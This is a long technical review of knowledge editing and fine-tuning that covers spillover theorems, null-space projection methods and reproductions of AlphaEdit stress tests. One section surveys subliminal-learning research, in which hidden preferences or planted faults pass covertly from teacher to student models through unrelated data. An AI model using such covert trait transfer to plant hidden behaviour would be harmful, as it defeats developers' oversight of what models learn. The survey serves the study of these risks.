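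Random testing is good at detecting broad damage, even to rare skills, because together these can account for a large share of queries. It is poor at detecting the loss of a particular rare skill. If a model had 1,000 such skills, which together accounted for a tenth of all queries, a hundred random probes would involve about ten of them. An alteration that damaged all 1,000 would change one answer in ten, and the probes would almost certainly reveal it. An alteration that destroyed only five would change 0.05 per cent of answers, and there would be a 95 per cent chance that no probe response changed.

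A developer who knows which skill matters can avoid the million queries by writing 100 that require that skill. This works only for skills someone has thought to list. Even a very long list can't guarantee that two models match on all inputs, because cryptographic results show that models can agree on every input a tester could feasibly try and still differ on others.

### Why small edits spread

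These calculations treat each query as unconnected to the others. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, uses the connections between queries to prove that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning on a few examples must change a model's outputs on other inputs.

Their theorem concerns gradients. For an input $x$, the *Jacobian* $J_x$ is a table showing how fast each output changes as each parameter changes. The rows of the Jacobians for the fine-tuning examples span a set of directions called the *fine-tuning tangent space*. Gradient descent starts by moving the parameters within this space. For some other population of inputs, the matrix $K=\mathbb{E}[J_x^\top J_x]$ records how strongly a step in each direction affects the outputs. The *tangent-space overlap* $\gamma$ is given by

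$$\gamma^2=\min_{v}\frac{v^\top Kv}{\|v\|^2},$$

where $v$ ranges over all nonzero directions in the tangent space. The overlap is positive only if every direction available to fine-tuning also affects the other population.

Awasthi and colleagues measure spillover as half the mean squared change in outputs on that population. With the scale of the outputs set to 1, they prove that

$$\text{spillover}\ \ge\ c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2.$$

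Here $r_0$ contains the model's errors on the fine-tuning examples before training, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the fastest rate at which any parameter step can change the outputs on those examples, and $c$ is a constant. In the proof, the parameters must move a distance of at least roughly $\|r_0\|/\sigma_{\max}$ to remove the errors. Nearly all of this movement stays in the tangent space, where each unit of movement produces a root-mean-square change of at least $\gamma$ in the other population's outputs.

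In a linear model with one output, $J_x$ is the input and $K$ is the covariance of the other population's inputs, so the spillover depends on covariance in the same way as in the edited layer above. If both populations are Gaussian with mean zero and covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the guaranteed spillover is proportional to $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1)^2$, which is zero only when the two populations lie in perpendicular subspaces.

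The theorem assumes squared loss and gradient descent that ends in an exact fit. There must be far fewer fine-tuning examples than parameters, and the parameters must stay close enough to their starting point that the Jacobians barely change. Adding examples weakens the bound, because $\gamma$ depends on the single direction with the least effect on the other population. For the same reason, a $\gamma$ of zero doesn't show that an edit is harmless. Spillover counts every change, including improvements.

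Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model, a two-layer network and a model with one attention layer. The inputs came from two populations, A and B, each lying close to six directions in an 80-dimensional space. They varied how many of these directions the populations shared. They then changed the labels of 32 examples from A, fine-tuned on those examples, and measured the spillover, which is the change in outputs on B. In the linear model, spillover rose from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.1555 with all six shared. In the attention model, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493.

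Penalising distance from the original weights made the parameters move much less, but spillover stayed large where the overlap was large. Making B's inputs more spread out, and therefore further from A's, increased spillover. Part of that increase occurs because larger inputs to a linear model produce larger changes in output. Still, the result counts against the intuition that inputs far from the edited ones are safe. None of these models is a language model, and Awasthi and colleagues say that fine-tuning real language models needs a more detailed study.

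### What changes when a probe set restricts the update

The theorem is about unconstrained gradient descent, where no part of the training discourages changes to other outputs. Awasthi and colleagues mention projection methods only as related work, but they recommend controlling the directions of an update as well as its size, and a projection does this. They don't work out how much of the theorem still holds when responses on a probe set are frozen, but it can be inferred from their proof.

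Under a projection, the parameters must still move at least as far as before, because that part of the proof holds for any small update that fits the examples. But the projection removes the protected part of each gradient, so $\gamma$ must be recomputed from what remains. If the protected directions include every direction the other population uses, the new $\gamma$ is zero and the theorem no longer guarantees any spillover. If that population relies on directions missing from the probes, $\gamma$ may stay positive, in which case some spillover is unavoidable.

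A projection can also make the remaining movement longer. For example, a model might have two parameters and one output, which must rise by 1 on a new example whose gradient is $(0.8,\,0.6)$. Unconstrained gradient descent moves the parameters by $(0.8,\,0.6)$. Adding a probe with gradient $(1,\,0)$ freezes the first parameter, so the second must move by $1/0.6$, or about 1.67. The output on an unsampled input with the same gradient as the probe then stays fixed instead of changing by 0.8, but the output on an unsampled input with gradient $(0,\,1)$ changes by about 1.67 instead of 0.6.

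Output matching is easier to fit into the theorem because, with a squared-error penalty, the probes are extra fine-tuning examples whose targets are the original outputs, so their initial errors are zero. The theorem then applies unchanged, with a tangent space spanned by both sets of examples. Adding a probe never raises $\gamma$ or lowers $\sigma_{\max}$, so the guaranteed spillover shrinks or stays the same. With 100,000 probes, this guaranteed spillover would probably be too small to matter, and the condition that examples be few would be hard to meet. The theorem therefore gives a reason to protect the right directions, but it doesn't prove that probe sets fail.

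### The case that few directions are enough

It may be better to judge a sample by the activation directions it spans than by the skills it includes. If a layer's activations on any text lie in the same few hundred directions, a sample that spans those directions fixes the layer's output for every input, including inputs that need skills the sample never exercises. A few hundred texts contain many thousands of tokens, each with its own activation, so a modest sample could be enough. In that case, the sample would not need the 30,000 probes required to include a rare skill, because even a rare skill may use common directions.

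Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) build a fine-tuning method on this idea in *LoRA-Null*. It modifies LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each matrix, written as the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Tang and colleagues ran 256 samples from NQ Open, a collection of factual questions, through the model and built $A$ from the directions in which the activations were weakest. In the stricter version, $A$ never changes, so the trained addition can respond only to the parts of an activation that were weak in the sample. They assume that these parts are negligible and don't report how many directions the activations fill.

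The table shows scores after fine-tuning with 128 directions per matrix. TriviaQA is another collection of factual questions. The last column gives the score on the skill being trained, measured by GSM8K for mathematics and HumanEval for code.

| Model and training | Method | TriviaQA | NQ Open | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | Before training | 52.5 | 18.8 | – |
| | Ordinary LoRA | 46.0 | 1.2 | 43.0 |
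| | $A$ frozen, random directions | 45.0 | 3.1 | 35.6 |
| | $A$ frozen, weakest directions | 51.0 | 9.8 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, code | Before training | 63.3 | 13.8 | – |
| | Ordinary LoRA | 60.2 | 11.6 | 45.3 |
| | $A$ frozen, random directions | 62.8 | 15.9 | 40.4 |
| | $A$ frozen, weakest directions | 61.8 | 12.8 | 45.7 |

For Llama 2, protection clearly extended to questions outside the sample, since the TriviaQA score fell by only 1.5 points. Oddly, the score on NQ Open, which supplied the probes, fell by almost half. Exact-match scoring may explain some of this drop, because training on worked solutions can change the form of an answer. For Llama 3, random directions preserved factual knowledge slightly better than the chosen ones, although the model also learned less code with them. The tests of old knowledge are all factual questions, like the probes, so they are weak evidence about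 other kinds of input.

The OPT-1.3b experiment supports the argument better because blocking a few dozen directions prevented most of the forgetting. The blocking prevented less forgetting on the ability tests than on text from the same collection as the probes.

A more basic difficulty is that a direction's strength in a covariance matrix depends on how often text uses it. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to a rare skill and has a component of squared strength 1 along a direction that no other text uses. The eigenvalue for that direction is 0.0001, a hundredth of AlphaEdit's usual cut-off. The projector will treat the direction as unused even if the sample contains the skill in its correct proportion, and a larger sample won't change this. The argument from few directions therefore works for rare skills that combine common directions in unusual ways, but not for skills that depend on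 directions of their own. Tang and colleagues' tests don't show how common that second kind of skill is.

### Matching outputs from a shared starting point

Research on *subliminal learning* gives another reason to expect wide protection. In the 2025 paper of that name, Cloud and colleagues had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", which started from the same model as the teacher, on the numbers alone. The student came to prefer owls as well. If matching a teacher on numbers can transmit a preference for owls, then matching the original model on encyclopaedia articles might preserve much more than knowledge of those articles.

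Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate as a local result about a single training step. The teacher and student start from the same parameters, and the teacher then moves by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, at the shared starting point, of the outputs that the student has to match. The student's first step $\delta$ is proportional to $J^\top J\Delta_T$, and therefore

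$$\Delta_T^\top\delta\ \propto\ \|J\Delta_T\|^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, and it points partly in the same direction whenever that change shows up in the matched outputs. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) states that this holds for any inputs, provided the student and teacher share an initialisation and the step is sufficiently small.

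None of these papers applies the theorem to probe sets, but the same algebra suggests how it would apply. Suppose an alteration has moved a model by $\Delta$ from its original parameters. A squared-error penalty on the probes then adds a step proportional to $-J^\top J\Delta$, which points partly back towards the original. This step changes weights that the model also uses for other inputs, so it may also restore answers to questions unrelated to the probes. The altered model meets the theorem's condition of a shared starting point because it began as a copy of the original.

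In experiments, it matters a great deal whether the two models started from the same weights. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, trained a small network to classify handwritten digits. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match, on random noise, extra outputs of the teacher that had played no part in the teacher's training. The student classified 75 per cent of real digits correctly without having seen any. A student that started from different random weights got 9.5 per cent, about what guessing would give. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that hidden traits transfer much more weakly between different language models than within one. Shared starting weights may not be strictly necessary, though. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes later theory that requires only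 compatible output layers. It also describes biases that passed between model families through a dataset of concise answers.

Li and colleagues also varied the prompts. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-7B with a hidden preference for cats. A student fine-tuned on the teacher's continuations of random numbers named the cat as its favourite animal in 90.8 per cent of responses, compared with 3.2 per cent without the training. The figure was 63.1 per cent when the student was trained on the teacher's responses to random gibberish, and 34.3 per cent for medical questions. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to unstructured inputs activating more of the network than text on a single topic does. If so, a probe set of varied or even random text might protect unrelated abilities better than one drawn from a single field. But gibberish is presumably at least as varied as numbers and transmitted the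 preference less often, so variety can't be the whole explanation.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that in open-weight models the effect depended on the size of the LoRA addition and disappeared when training updated all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without a system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9 per cent. If freezing responses on a probe set protects capabilities by the same mechanism, that protection may depend just as much on the wording around the probes.

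The theorem's restriction to one small step also matters in practice. In Chauhan and Shah's digit experiments, students scored 54 per cent when the teacher had trained at a moderate learning rate. They fell to chance when a higher rate had moved the teacher's weights further from their starting point, although the teacher still classified 95 per cent of digits correctly. Even near the starting point, the student's first step may point in a poor direction. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) studies teachers altered by adding a known vector to their activations. The student's initial gradient can be poorly aligned with that vector because it favours directions to which the matched outputs are most sensitive, and correcting the misalignment takes many more steps.

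Subliminal learning differs from using a probe set mainly in that matching the teacher is the only objective moving the student's weights. In editing or unlearning, a second objective also moves them, and the penalty resists only changes that affect the probes' outputs. Once $J\Delta=0$, the penalty no longer opposes the change, however large $\Delta$ is. Zhang and Chen point out that in distillation, matching outputs cannot recover a parameter change that leaves those outputs unaltered.

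They also tested how much a teacher network's ordinary outputs reveal about its behaviour on other inputs. They gave the teacher a hidden fault that made it confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained students to match only its answers about handwritten digits. Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, picked up practically none of the fault. A very narrow fully connected network showed it at 41 per cent of the teacher's rate, and wider ones showed it less. Simulated quantum networks picked up nearly all of it. So for conventional networks, holding the answers about digits fixed would probably do little to protect the answers about clothes.

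Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, show that models that agree equally well with a teacher on a sample can have very different abilities on other inputs. Their students matched a digit classifier's extra outputs on noise and averaged 55 per cent accuracy on real digits. In a second set of runs, Kitkana and Arora removed from each training step the part that would have improved digit recognition. That part was tiny, since the gradients for matching the teacher and for recognising digits were almost at right angles (their average cosine was 0.0075). These students matched the teacher on noise as well as the first group did, but their accuracy on digits was 10 per cent, which is chance.

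Kitkana and Arora also tried a safeguard much like a probe set. While the student learned from the teacher, a KL penalty kept its extra outputs on the noise close to those of the original, untrained network. The penalty was at full strength for the first of five passes through the data, then faded to zero. Accuracy on digits still reached 49 per cent, so the penalty did not prevent most of the unintended change. Keeping it at full strength might have prevented more, but in this experiment it would also have opposed the intended training, which acted on the same outputs.

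## Experiments in knowledge editing

Researchers knew before AlphaEdit that editing can ruin a model. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount several cases in *Moir*. In a 2024 experiment, one round of edits to less than one per cent of the weights of LLaMA-1, an early open model, brought its accuracy on unrelated tasks close to zero. Long series of MEMIT edits destroyed models' ability to solve mathematical problems. In code models, editing cut the share of syntactically valid programs by up to 86 percentage points. Fang and colleagues saw similar damage when they ran AlphaEdit's predecessors on Llama 3. After 2,000 edits, the model's scores on all six general tests were falling rapidly towards zero.

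The usual editing scores can miss such a collapse. They cover the new facts, paraphrases of them, and *neighbouring facts*, which are statements of the same kind about similar subjects. If an edit makes the model say that Apple developed Chrome, a neighbouring fact might be that Google developed Android. Kwon and colleagues point out that questions so similar to the edits can't detect the loss of other abilities.

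Two experiments from 2026 test AlphaEdit's protection more severely. One applies many more edits than AlphaEdit's developers did. The other replaces the Wikipedia sample with different text and changes nothing else in the method.

### The original results, repeated

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) ran the official code on the three original models, making 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The table compares their percentages with those of Fang and colleagues. A new fact counts as learned if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. A neighbouring fact counts as intact if the model still gives the true object a higher probability than the false one. Both measures compare two options, so a model that guessed would score about 50% on either.

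| Model | New facts, original | New facts, repeated | Neighbouring facts, unedited | Neighbouring facts, original | Neighbouring facts, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.9 | 99.3 | 89.5 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 99.8 | 83.4 | 75.5 | 75.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 99.5 | 78.1 | 66.4 | 66.1 |

The reproduction succeeded and confirmed a weakness visible in the original results. Llama 3 lost about 20 points on neighbouring facts, more than half of its margin over guessing. On ZsRE, the other collection, accuracy on neighbouring questions rose by a point.

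In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) used a stricter test. They kept only facts that the unedited model stated correctly, so that model scored 100 by construction, and checked whether the edited model still gave the same answers. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in batches of 100, Llama 3 still gave 31 per cent of the neighbouring answers, GPT-J 49 per cent and Qwen2.5 7B 43 per cent. When they applied the edits one at a time, Llama 3 gave 16.5 per cent. Yet after the batched edits, Llama 3's average on the six general tests that Fang and colleagues used fell only from 63.4 to 62.2.

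These neighbouring facts are encyclopaedic statements, like AlphaEdit's probes, so protection can fail even within the probe set's subject matter. They are also an unusually hard case, because CounterFact uses facts chosen for their closeness to the edited ones. A random fact from Wikipedia would probably survive editing much more often.

Park and colleagues trace the damage to a component that the keys of different subjects share. They collected the keys of 10,000 subjects and found the directions in which these keys were strongest. At the first edited layer, these shared directions accounted for 81 per cent of AlphaEdit's effect on neighbouring prompts, measured by squared length, and 68 per cent of MEMIT's. Their method, SUIT, keeps AlphaEdit's projector but removes the shared component from each new key and limits how the edit may change the output. SUIT preserved 74 per cent of Llama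 3's answers to neighbouring prompts, and 99.7 per cent of the edits succeeded.

It seems odd that a projector meant to protect heavily used directions left these unprotected. A likely reason is that AlphaEdit's covariance averages over ordinary text, while the shared component appears at the last token of a name. Most tokens in an article are not the ends of names, so a direction can be strong at the last token of every name and still fall below the threshold.

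### Up to 10,000 edits

Fang and colleagues stopped their general tests at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 and tested the models after every thousand. They added BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous and checks whether the model refuses only the dangerous ones. The table shows F1 scores (1 is perfect) for Llama 3 8B.

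| Edits | MMLU | BoolQ | Film reviews | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 8,000 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The claim that general ability survives 3,000 edits is fairly well supported. Between 5,000 and 6,000 edits, however, the BoolQ score drops from 0.61 to 0.15. On a test with two equally common answers, a model that always gives the same one gets an F1 score of 0.33, so the XSTest score suggests that the model had begun to treat dangerous and harmless requests alike. The BoolQ score of 0.08 is below even this 0.33 baseline, presumably because many replies were neither yes nor no.

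A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, failed much sooner. After 2,000 edits, its MMLU score had dropped from 0.54 to 0.09 and its BoolQ score from 0.58 to 0.07. Its editing scores did not reflect this decline, as it had learned 97 per cent of the new facts and its score of 66 per cent on neighbouring facts was close to the larger model's 69. This is a clear case of *silent degradation*, a loss of ability that neither the probe set nor the reported benchmarks reveal.

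The two older models appear more robust, but their scores had less room to fall. Over the 10,000 edits, GPT-J's MMLU score fell from 0.19 to 0.16 and its BoolQ score rose from 0.57 to 0.60. Its score on film reviews, which started higher, fell from 0.75 to 0.55.

### A strange recovery and incoherent text

Suresh and Hariharan also repeated the CounterFact tests at 5,000 and 10,000 edits. At 5,000, all four models scored close to chance, with 48 to 49 per cent on new facts and 47 to 51 per cent on neighbouring ones. At 10,000, GPT-J was back at 98 per cent on new facts and Llama 3 8B at 69 per cent, while the other two had not recovered. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J really recovered or the evaluation went wrong.

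The evidence suggests an error at 5,000 edits. In their own general tests after that many edits, GPT-J scored 0.77 on film reviews and 0.68 on BoolQ, both above its unedited scores. Most of its other scores had fallen, by up to 0.10, but a model reduced to guessing would be unlikely to do so well on film reviews. Liu and colleagues, whose BetaEdit experiments measured the leakage from AlphaEdit's projector, also applied AlphaEdit to GPT-J. They made one edit at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the new object was the model's top answer. Under these harder conditions, GPT-J stated 95.9 per cent of the new facts after 5,000 edits and 82.6 per cent after 10,000, with no sign of a collapse in between. The case for a decline after about 5,000 edits therefore rests on the general tests, where Llama 3's scores fall over several successive measurements.

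A second puzzle is the CounterFact score that compares a model's continuations with reference texts about the new object. Fang and colleagues report 32.4 for Llama 3 after 2,000 edits, but Suresh and Hariharan got 3.4. Their unedited model scored 3.6, against 24.1 in the original paper, so at least part of the problem existed before editing. They suspect the repository's text-generation function, which may misalign its stored context when the prompts in a batch have different lengths. A standard generator that handled prompts individually brought the unedited model closer to the published score, but the edited models' text stayed incoherent.

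A third group's results make a fault in the code or its software environment more likely. Park and colleagues measured 38.6 on the same score after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3, up from 20.9 before editing. The question still matters because the main editing scores only compare the probabilities of short answers, so a model could do well on them without being able to write a coherent paragraph.

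### Models that AlphaEdit could not edit

AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 3B, which learned 99.8 per cent of 2,000 new facts and lost four points on neighbouring facts. It failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, two small models from Microsoft and Google. Both ended with fewer than half of the CounterFact edits correct, about what guessing would give. On ZsRE, Gemma-2's accuracy on the edited questions dropped from 10.9 to 0.4 per cent, and Phi-3's from 2.2 to zero.

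Phi-3's results on CounterFact provide little evidence about protection. The unedited model already scored 46 per cent on "new" facts, and for the prompt "The capital of France is" it gave Berlin a slightly higher probability than Paris. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Phi-3's fused attention matrices cause errors in the procedure for locating facts, but did not confirm this.

Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the rest of the network's signal. Suresh and Hariharan argue that this undermines the null-space guarantee, which seems too strong, because an edit that leaves a matrix's output for some key exactly unchanged also leaves the rescaled output unchanged. The rescaling does disrupt the calculation of the output needed for a new fact, and it could magnify leakage where the original output is small. Whatever the cause, Gemma-2's score on neighbouring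 CounterFact facts fell from 86 to 55 per cent, even though most of the edits had failed.

### Changing only the reference text

Stress tests show when protection gives out, but they can't tell whether a better sample would have prevented it. Kwon and colleagues tested this directly. They begin by proving that reference text affects the update only through the covariance of its keys. Suppose an editor wants the cheapest update that writes the new facts exactly:

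$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathrm{tr}(G\,\Delta\,C_0\,\Delta^\top)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta K_1=R.$$

As before, $C_0$ is the covariance of the sampled keys, $K_1$ holds the keys of the new facts, and $R$ is the required change in output. The matrix $G$ records how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in each direction of the layer's output, which also depends on the text. The solution is

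$$\Delta^\star=R\,(K_1^\top C_0^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^\top C_0^{-1},$$

and $G$ has disappeared. To see why, write any other update that fits the facts as $\Delta^\star+\delta$. Both updates give the same output for the new keys, so $\delta K_1=0$. Multiplying the solution by $C_0$ leaves $K_1^\top$ at its right-hand end, and the cross term in the cost therefore contains $K_1^\top\delta^\top=0$. The cost rises by $\mathrm{tr}(G\delta C_0\delta^\top)$, which is never negative. So $\Delta^\star$ is optimal for every $G$.

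MEMIT replaces the exact constraint with a penalty, and AlphaEdit computes a projector, but both use only the covariance matrix $C_0$ from the sample. Two collections of text with the same covariance would give identical updates, even if their subjects were different. An experimenter can therefore change only this matrix and attribute any difference in results to it.

The matrix is usually computed from Wikipedia text. *AnyEdit++* (2026) still lists the same source, sample size and penalty weight as *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* did in 2022. Kwon and colleagues compared 100,000 Wikipedia articles with the model's original training mixture, which is public for OLMo-2, and with text that the model generates itself, the method they call Moir.

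To make this text, they gave the model a single token chosen at random from its vocabulary and let it continue for up to 256 tokens, repeating this 100,000 times and filtering nothing out. Generation takes about two hours per model. The results include database queries, web pages, C++ code, quiz questions, French chemistry and the start of a proof. When they started from only the marker that begins every text, over half of OLMo-2's continuations opened with the marker for an assistant's reply, and many of those then solved an exercise or refused a request. With a random first token, the most common opening appeared in less than one per cent of continuations.

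Kwon and colleagues edited three instruction-tuned models, OLMo-2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They wrote facts from CounterFact either in one joint update or one at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent after they wrote 20,000 facts jointly with AlphaEdit.

| Model | GSM8K, unedited | GSM8K, Wikipedia | GSM8K, own text | MMLU, unedited | MMLU, Wikipedia | MMLU, own text |
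|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 77.3 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 59.2 | 58.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.8 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.2 | 10.9 | 79.9 | 73.0 | 53.5 | 67.7 |

In the paper's most striking result, Qwen3 lost almost all of its ability to solve school mathematics problems when the reference was Wikipedia, but kept about nine tenths of it when the reference was its own text. Kwon and colleagues describe this as a collapse of mathematics and code while encyclopaedic knowledge stays intact, but their full results do not support the claim about encyclopaedic knowledge. Qwen3 lost nearly 20 points on MMLU with the Wikipedia sample and about five with its own text. The loss was much worse in mathematics, but it also affected subjects that Wikipedia covers.

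Updating with 20,000 facts was also a less harsh test than it sounds. A joint update has to fit all the new facts at once, so it fits each one less well as their number grows. With the Wikipedia sample, Qwen3 predicted 81 per cent of the new facts' tokens correctly after an update with 5,000 facts, but only 39 per cent after one with 20,000. Its GSM8K score was 12.4 after the smaller update and 10.9 after the larger one.

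Results from the other two models support using the Wikipedia sample. It contains hardly any worked arithmetic, yet OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1 kept over 90 per cent of their GSM8K scores, and switching to generated text made almost no difference. When Kwon and colleagues instead made 5,000 edits one at a time, OLMo-2 again kept over 90 per cent with either text, while Llama 3.1 kept about 85 per cent with Wikipedia and 89 per cent with generated text. Processing encyclopaedic text apparently uses most of the directions these models need for mathematics, or something other than the sample's content protected their scores.

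The projector's threshold may be part of the answer. A lower threshold protects more directions, and Kwon and colleagues chose it separately for each model from values between 0.0005 and 0.02. Their Llama 3.1 still scored 66.6 on MMLU after 5,000 single edits with the Wikipedia sample. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a fixed threshold of 0.02, Llama 3 had broken down completely by 5,000 edits. The two groups used different versions of the model and slightly different layers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

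### The editor matters as well as the text

Generated text helped MEMIT on all three models. Llama 3.1 scored 61.0 on HumanEval before editing. After MEMIT jointly wrote 1,000 facts into it, it scored 27.4 with the Wikipedia sample and 51.8 with generated text. On GSM8K, it scored 50.8 with Wikipedia and 64.5 with generated text. The share of new facts learned was nearly the same, at 95 and 96 per cent, so the difference can't be due to weaker editing. But generated text only delayed the collapse. With 3,000 facts, the GSM8K score was zero with Wikipedia and 11.3 with generated text, and with 5,000 it was close to zero for both.

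MEMIT's greater sensitivity to the text is expected, because its update depends on how strong each direction is in the sample, while AlphaEdit's depends only on which directions pass the threshold.

The next table shows Qwen3's accuracy after 5,000 single edits with each combination of editor and text.

| Editor | Reference text | New facts | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 73.0 | 88.2 |
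| MEMIT | Wikipedia | 94.3 | 65.3 | 74.1 |
| MEMIT | own text | 91.2 | 70.8 | 86.3 |
| AlphaEdit | Wikipedia | 81.4 | 40.2 | 0.2 |
| AlphaEdit | own text | 85.3 | 60.9 | 56.5 |

With the same Wikipedia sample, MEMIT preserved most of the model's mathematical ability and AlphaEdit destroyed it, so a poor sample alone does not explain the collapse. AlphaEdit drops the penalty on changes in directions below its threshold, and in Qwen3 some of those directions evidently matter for arithmetic. Using generated text as the sample prevented much of the damage, and in this setting AlphaEdit also stored slightly more of the new facts.

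Another possible explanation for the AlphaEdit results is that generated text protected more directions, as well as more relevant ones. AlphaEdit's threshold is a fixed number, so text with stronger or more varied keys pushes more directions above it. Qwen3's joint updates are consistent with this. With 10,000 facts, the model learned 62 per cent of the new facts with Wikipedia and 47 per cent with generated text. Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments on OPT-1.3b avoided the problem by comparing projectors of equal size.

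After 5,000 single AlphaEdit edits, however, all three models were less accurate on neighbouring facts with generated text than with Wikipedia: 45 against 61 per cent for OLMo-2, 43 against 54 for Llama 3.1, and 37 against 57 for Qwen3. Kwon and colleagues say that their method extends protection to new abilities without taking it from others, but some protection appears to have moved from encyclopaedic facts to mathematics and code. A developer could average the covariances from both kinds of text into one matrix, which might keep more of each benefit.

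### Does subject matter explain the difference?

Kwon and colleagues attribute this to Wikipedia covering too few subjects. Their best test of that explanation uses OLMo-2, whose training text is public. They computed a covariance from that text in its official proportions: about 95 per cent web pages, 2 per cent code, 2 per cent scientific papers, 0.6 per cent mathematics and 0.1 per cent Wikipedia. They also tried a different sample of Wikipedia from Dolma, a public collection of training text. The table shows percentages after MEMIT wrote 2,000 facts into the model jointly.

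| Reference text | New facts | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 59.2 | 77.3 | 39.0 |
| Wikipedia, usual sample | 83.0 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 14.0 |
| Wikipedia, from Dolma | 78.9 | 55.0 | 37.8 | 23.2 |
| Original training mixture | 78.7 | 55.2 | 48.5 | 23.8 |
| Model's own text | 76.7 | 54.8 | 48.3 | 26.8 |

The HumanEval scores fit the explanation poorly. Replacing the usual Wikipedia sample with the one from Dolma raised the score from 14.0 to 23.2, or from 23 to 38 of the 164 problems. With the full mixture, which contains real code, the model solved only one more problem, a gain of 0.6 points.

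Three things unrelated to covering code may have contributed to the jump between the two Wikipedia samples. One is chance, since a gap of 15 problems is only about twice the standard error. Another is a weaker update. MEMIT learned about four percentage points fewer of the new facts with the Dolma sample, and an update that writes less usually does less damage. Finally, the two samples may differ in formatting or cleaning, and thus in their covariance, even though they cover the same subjects.

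For mathematics, by contrast, text beyond Wikipedia clearly helped. The Dolma sample raised the GSM8K score by 2.6 points, which could be chance, and the mixture raised it by another 10.7. These two texts are the fairest to compare, because MEMIT added almost exactly the same share of new facts with each.

The *mathematical* text did not necessarily help. It makes up only 0.6 per cent of the mixture. Web pages make up 95 per cent, and they may have helped instead, because school word problems are mostly short stories about shopping, journeys and sharing things out. But MEMIT weights directions by the inverse of their strength, so even 0.6 per cent could matter if the mathematical text uses directions that are almost absent from Wikipedia. Kwon and colleagues computed a separate covariance for each part of the mixture, so they could settle the question by leaving out one part at a time, but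 they report results only for the official proportions.

The advantage also varied with the number of edits. After 1,000 edits, OLMo-2 scored highest on HumanEval with the usual Wikipedia sample (34.1), followed by the mixture (33.5) and its own text (29.8). After 5,000, it scored below 5 per cent on HumanEval and about 5 per cent or less on GSM8K with all three.

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) questions whether editors need a covariance. It reports that the keys of different subjects are nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.04 in one comparison), so an edit to one subject should hardly affect another even without protection. It also argues that dividing by the covariance magnifies small differences between phrasings of the same question, which makes an edit fail when the user rewords the question. But the evidence for safety comes from comparing keys of different subjects, which does not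 guarantee that arithmetic or code is safe. Park and colleagues' finding of a strong component common to many subjects also counts against the claim that edits are safe without protection.

### What generated text may leave out

A model's own text is an attractive probe set because most developers keep their training data private, and because later training changes how a model uses its layers. Kwon and colleagues support the second reason by comparing the probabilities OLMo-2 assigns to various texts. The probabilities of its generated text are much closer to those of its instruction-training data than Wikipedia's are. This is weak evidence that the generated text covers the same subjects as that data, since two collections can be equally probable and concern entirely different subjects.

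The choice of one random token is also based on fairly small differences. Averaged over tests with 1,000 to 5,000 edits, the combined preservation score was 0.61 with one random token, between 0.57 and 0.58 with two to four, and 0.54 with none. At 1,000 edits the order reversed, and one random token gave the lowest score.

Rare skills are the main concern. Directions that only a rare skill uses get almost no weight in the covariance, however large the sample, and this is as true of generated text as of any other. Some skills may never appear, because the model uses them only in response to a detailed request, which a random token doesn't provide. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a model whose training has made its output very uniform might under-sample specialised abilities. Their six benchmarks cover common skills, so they don't measure how often this happens.

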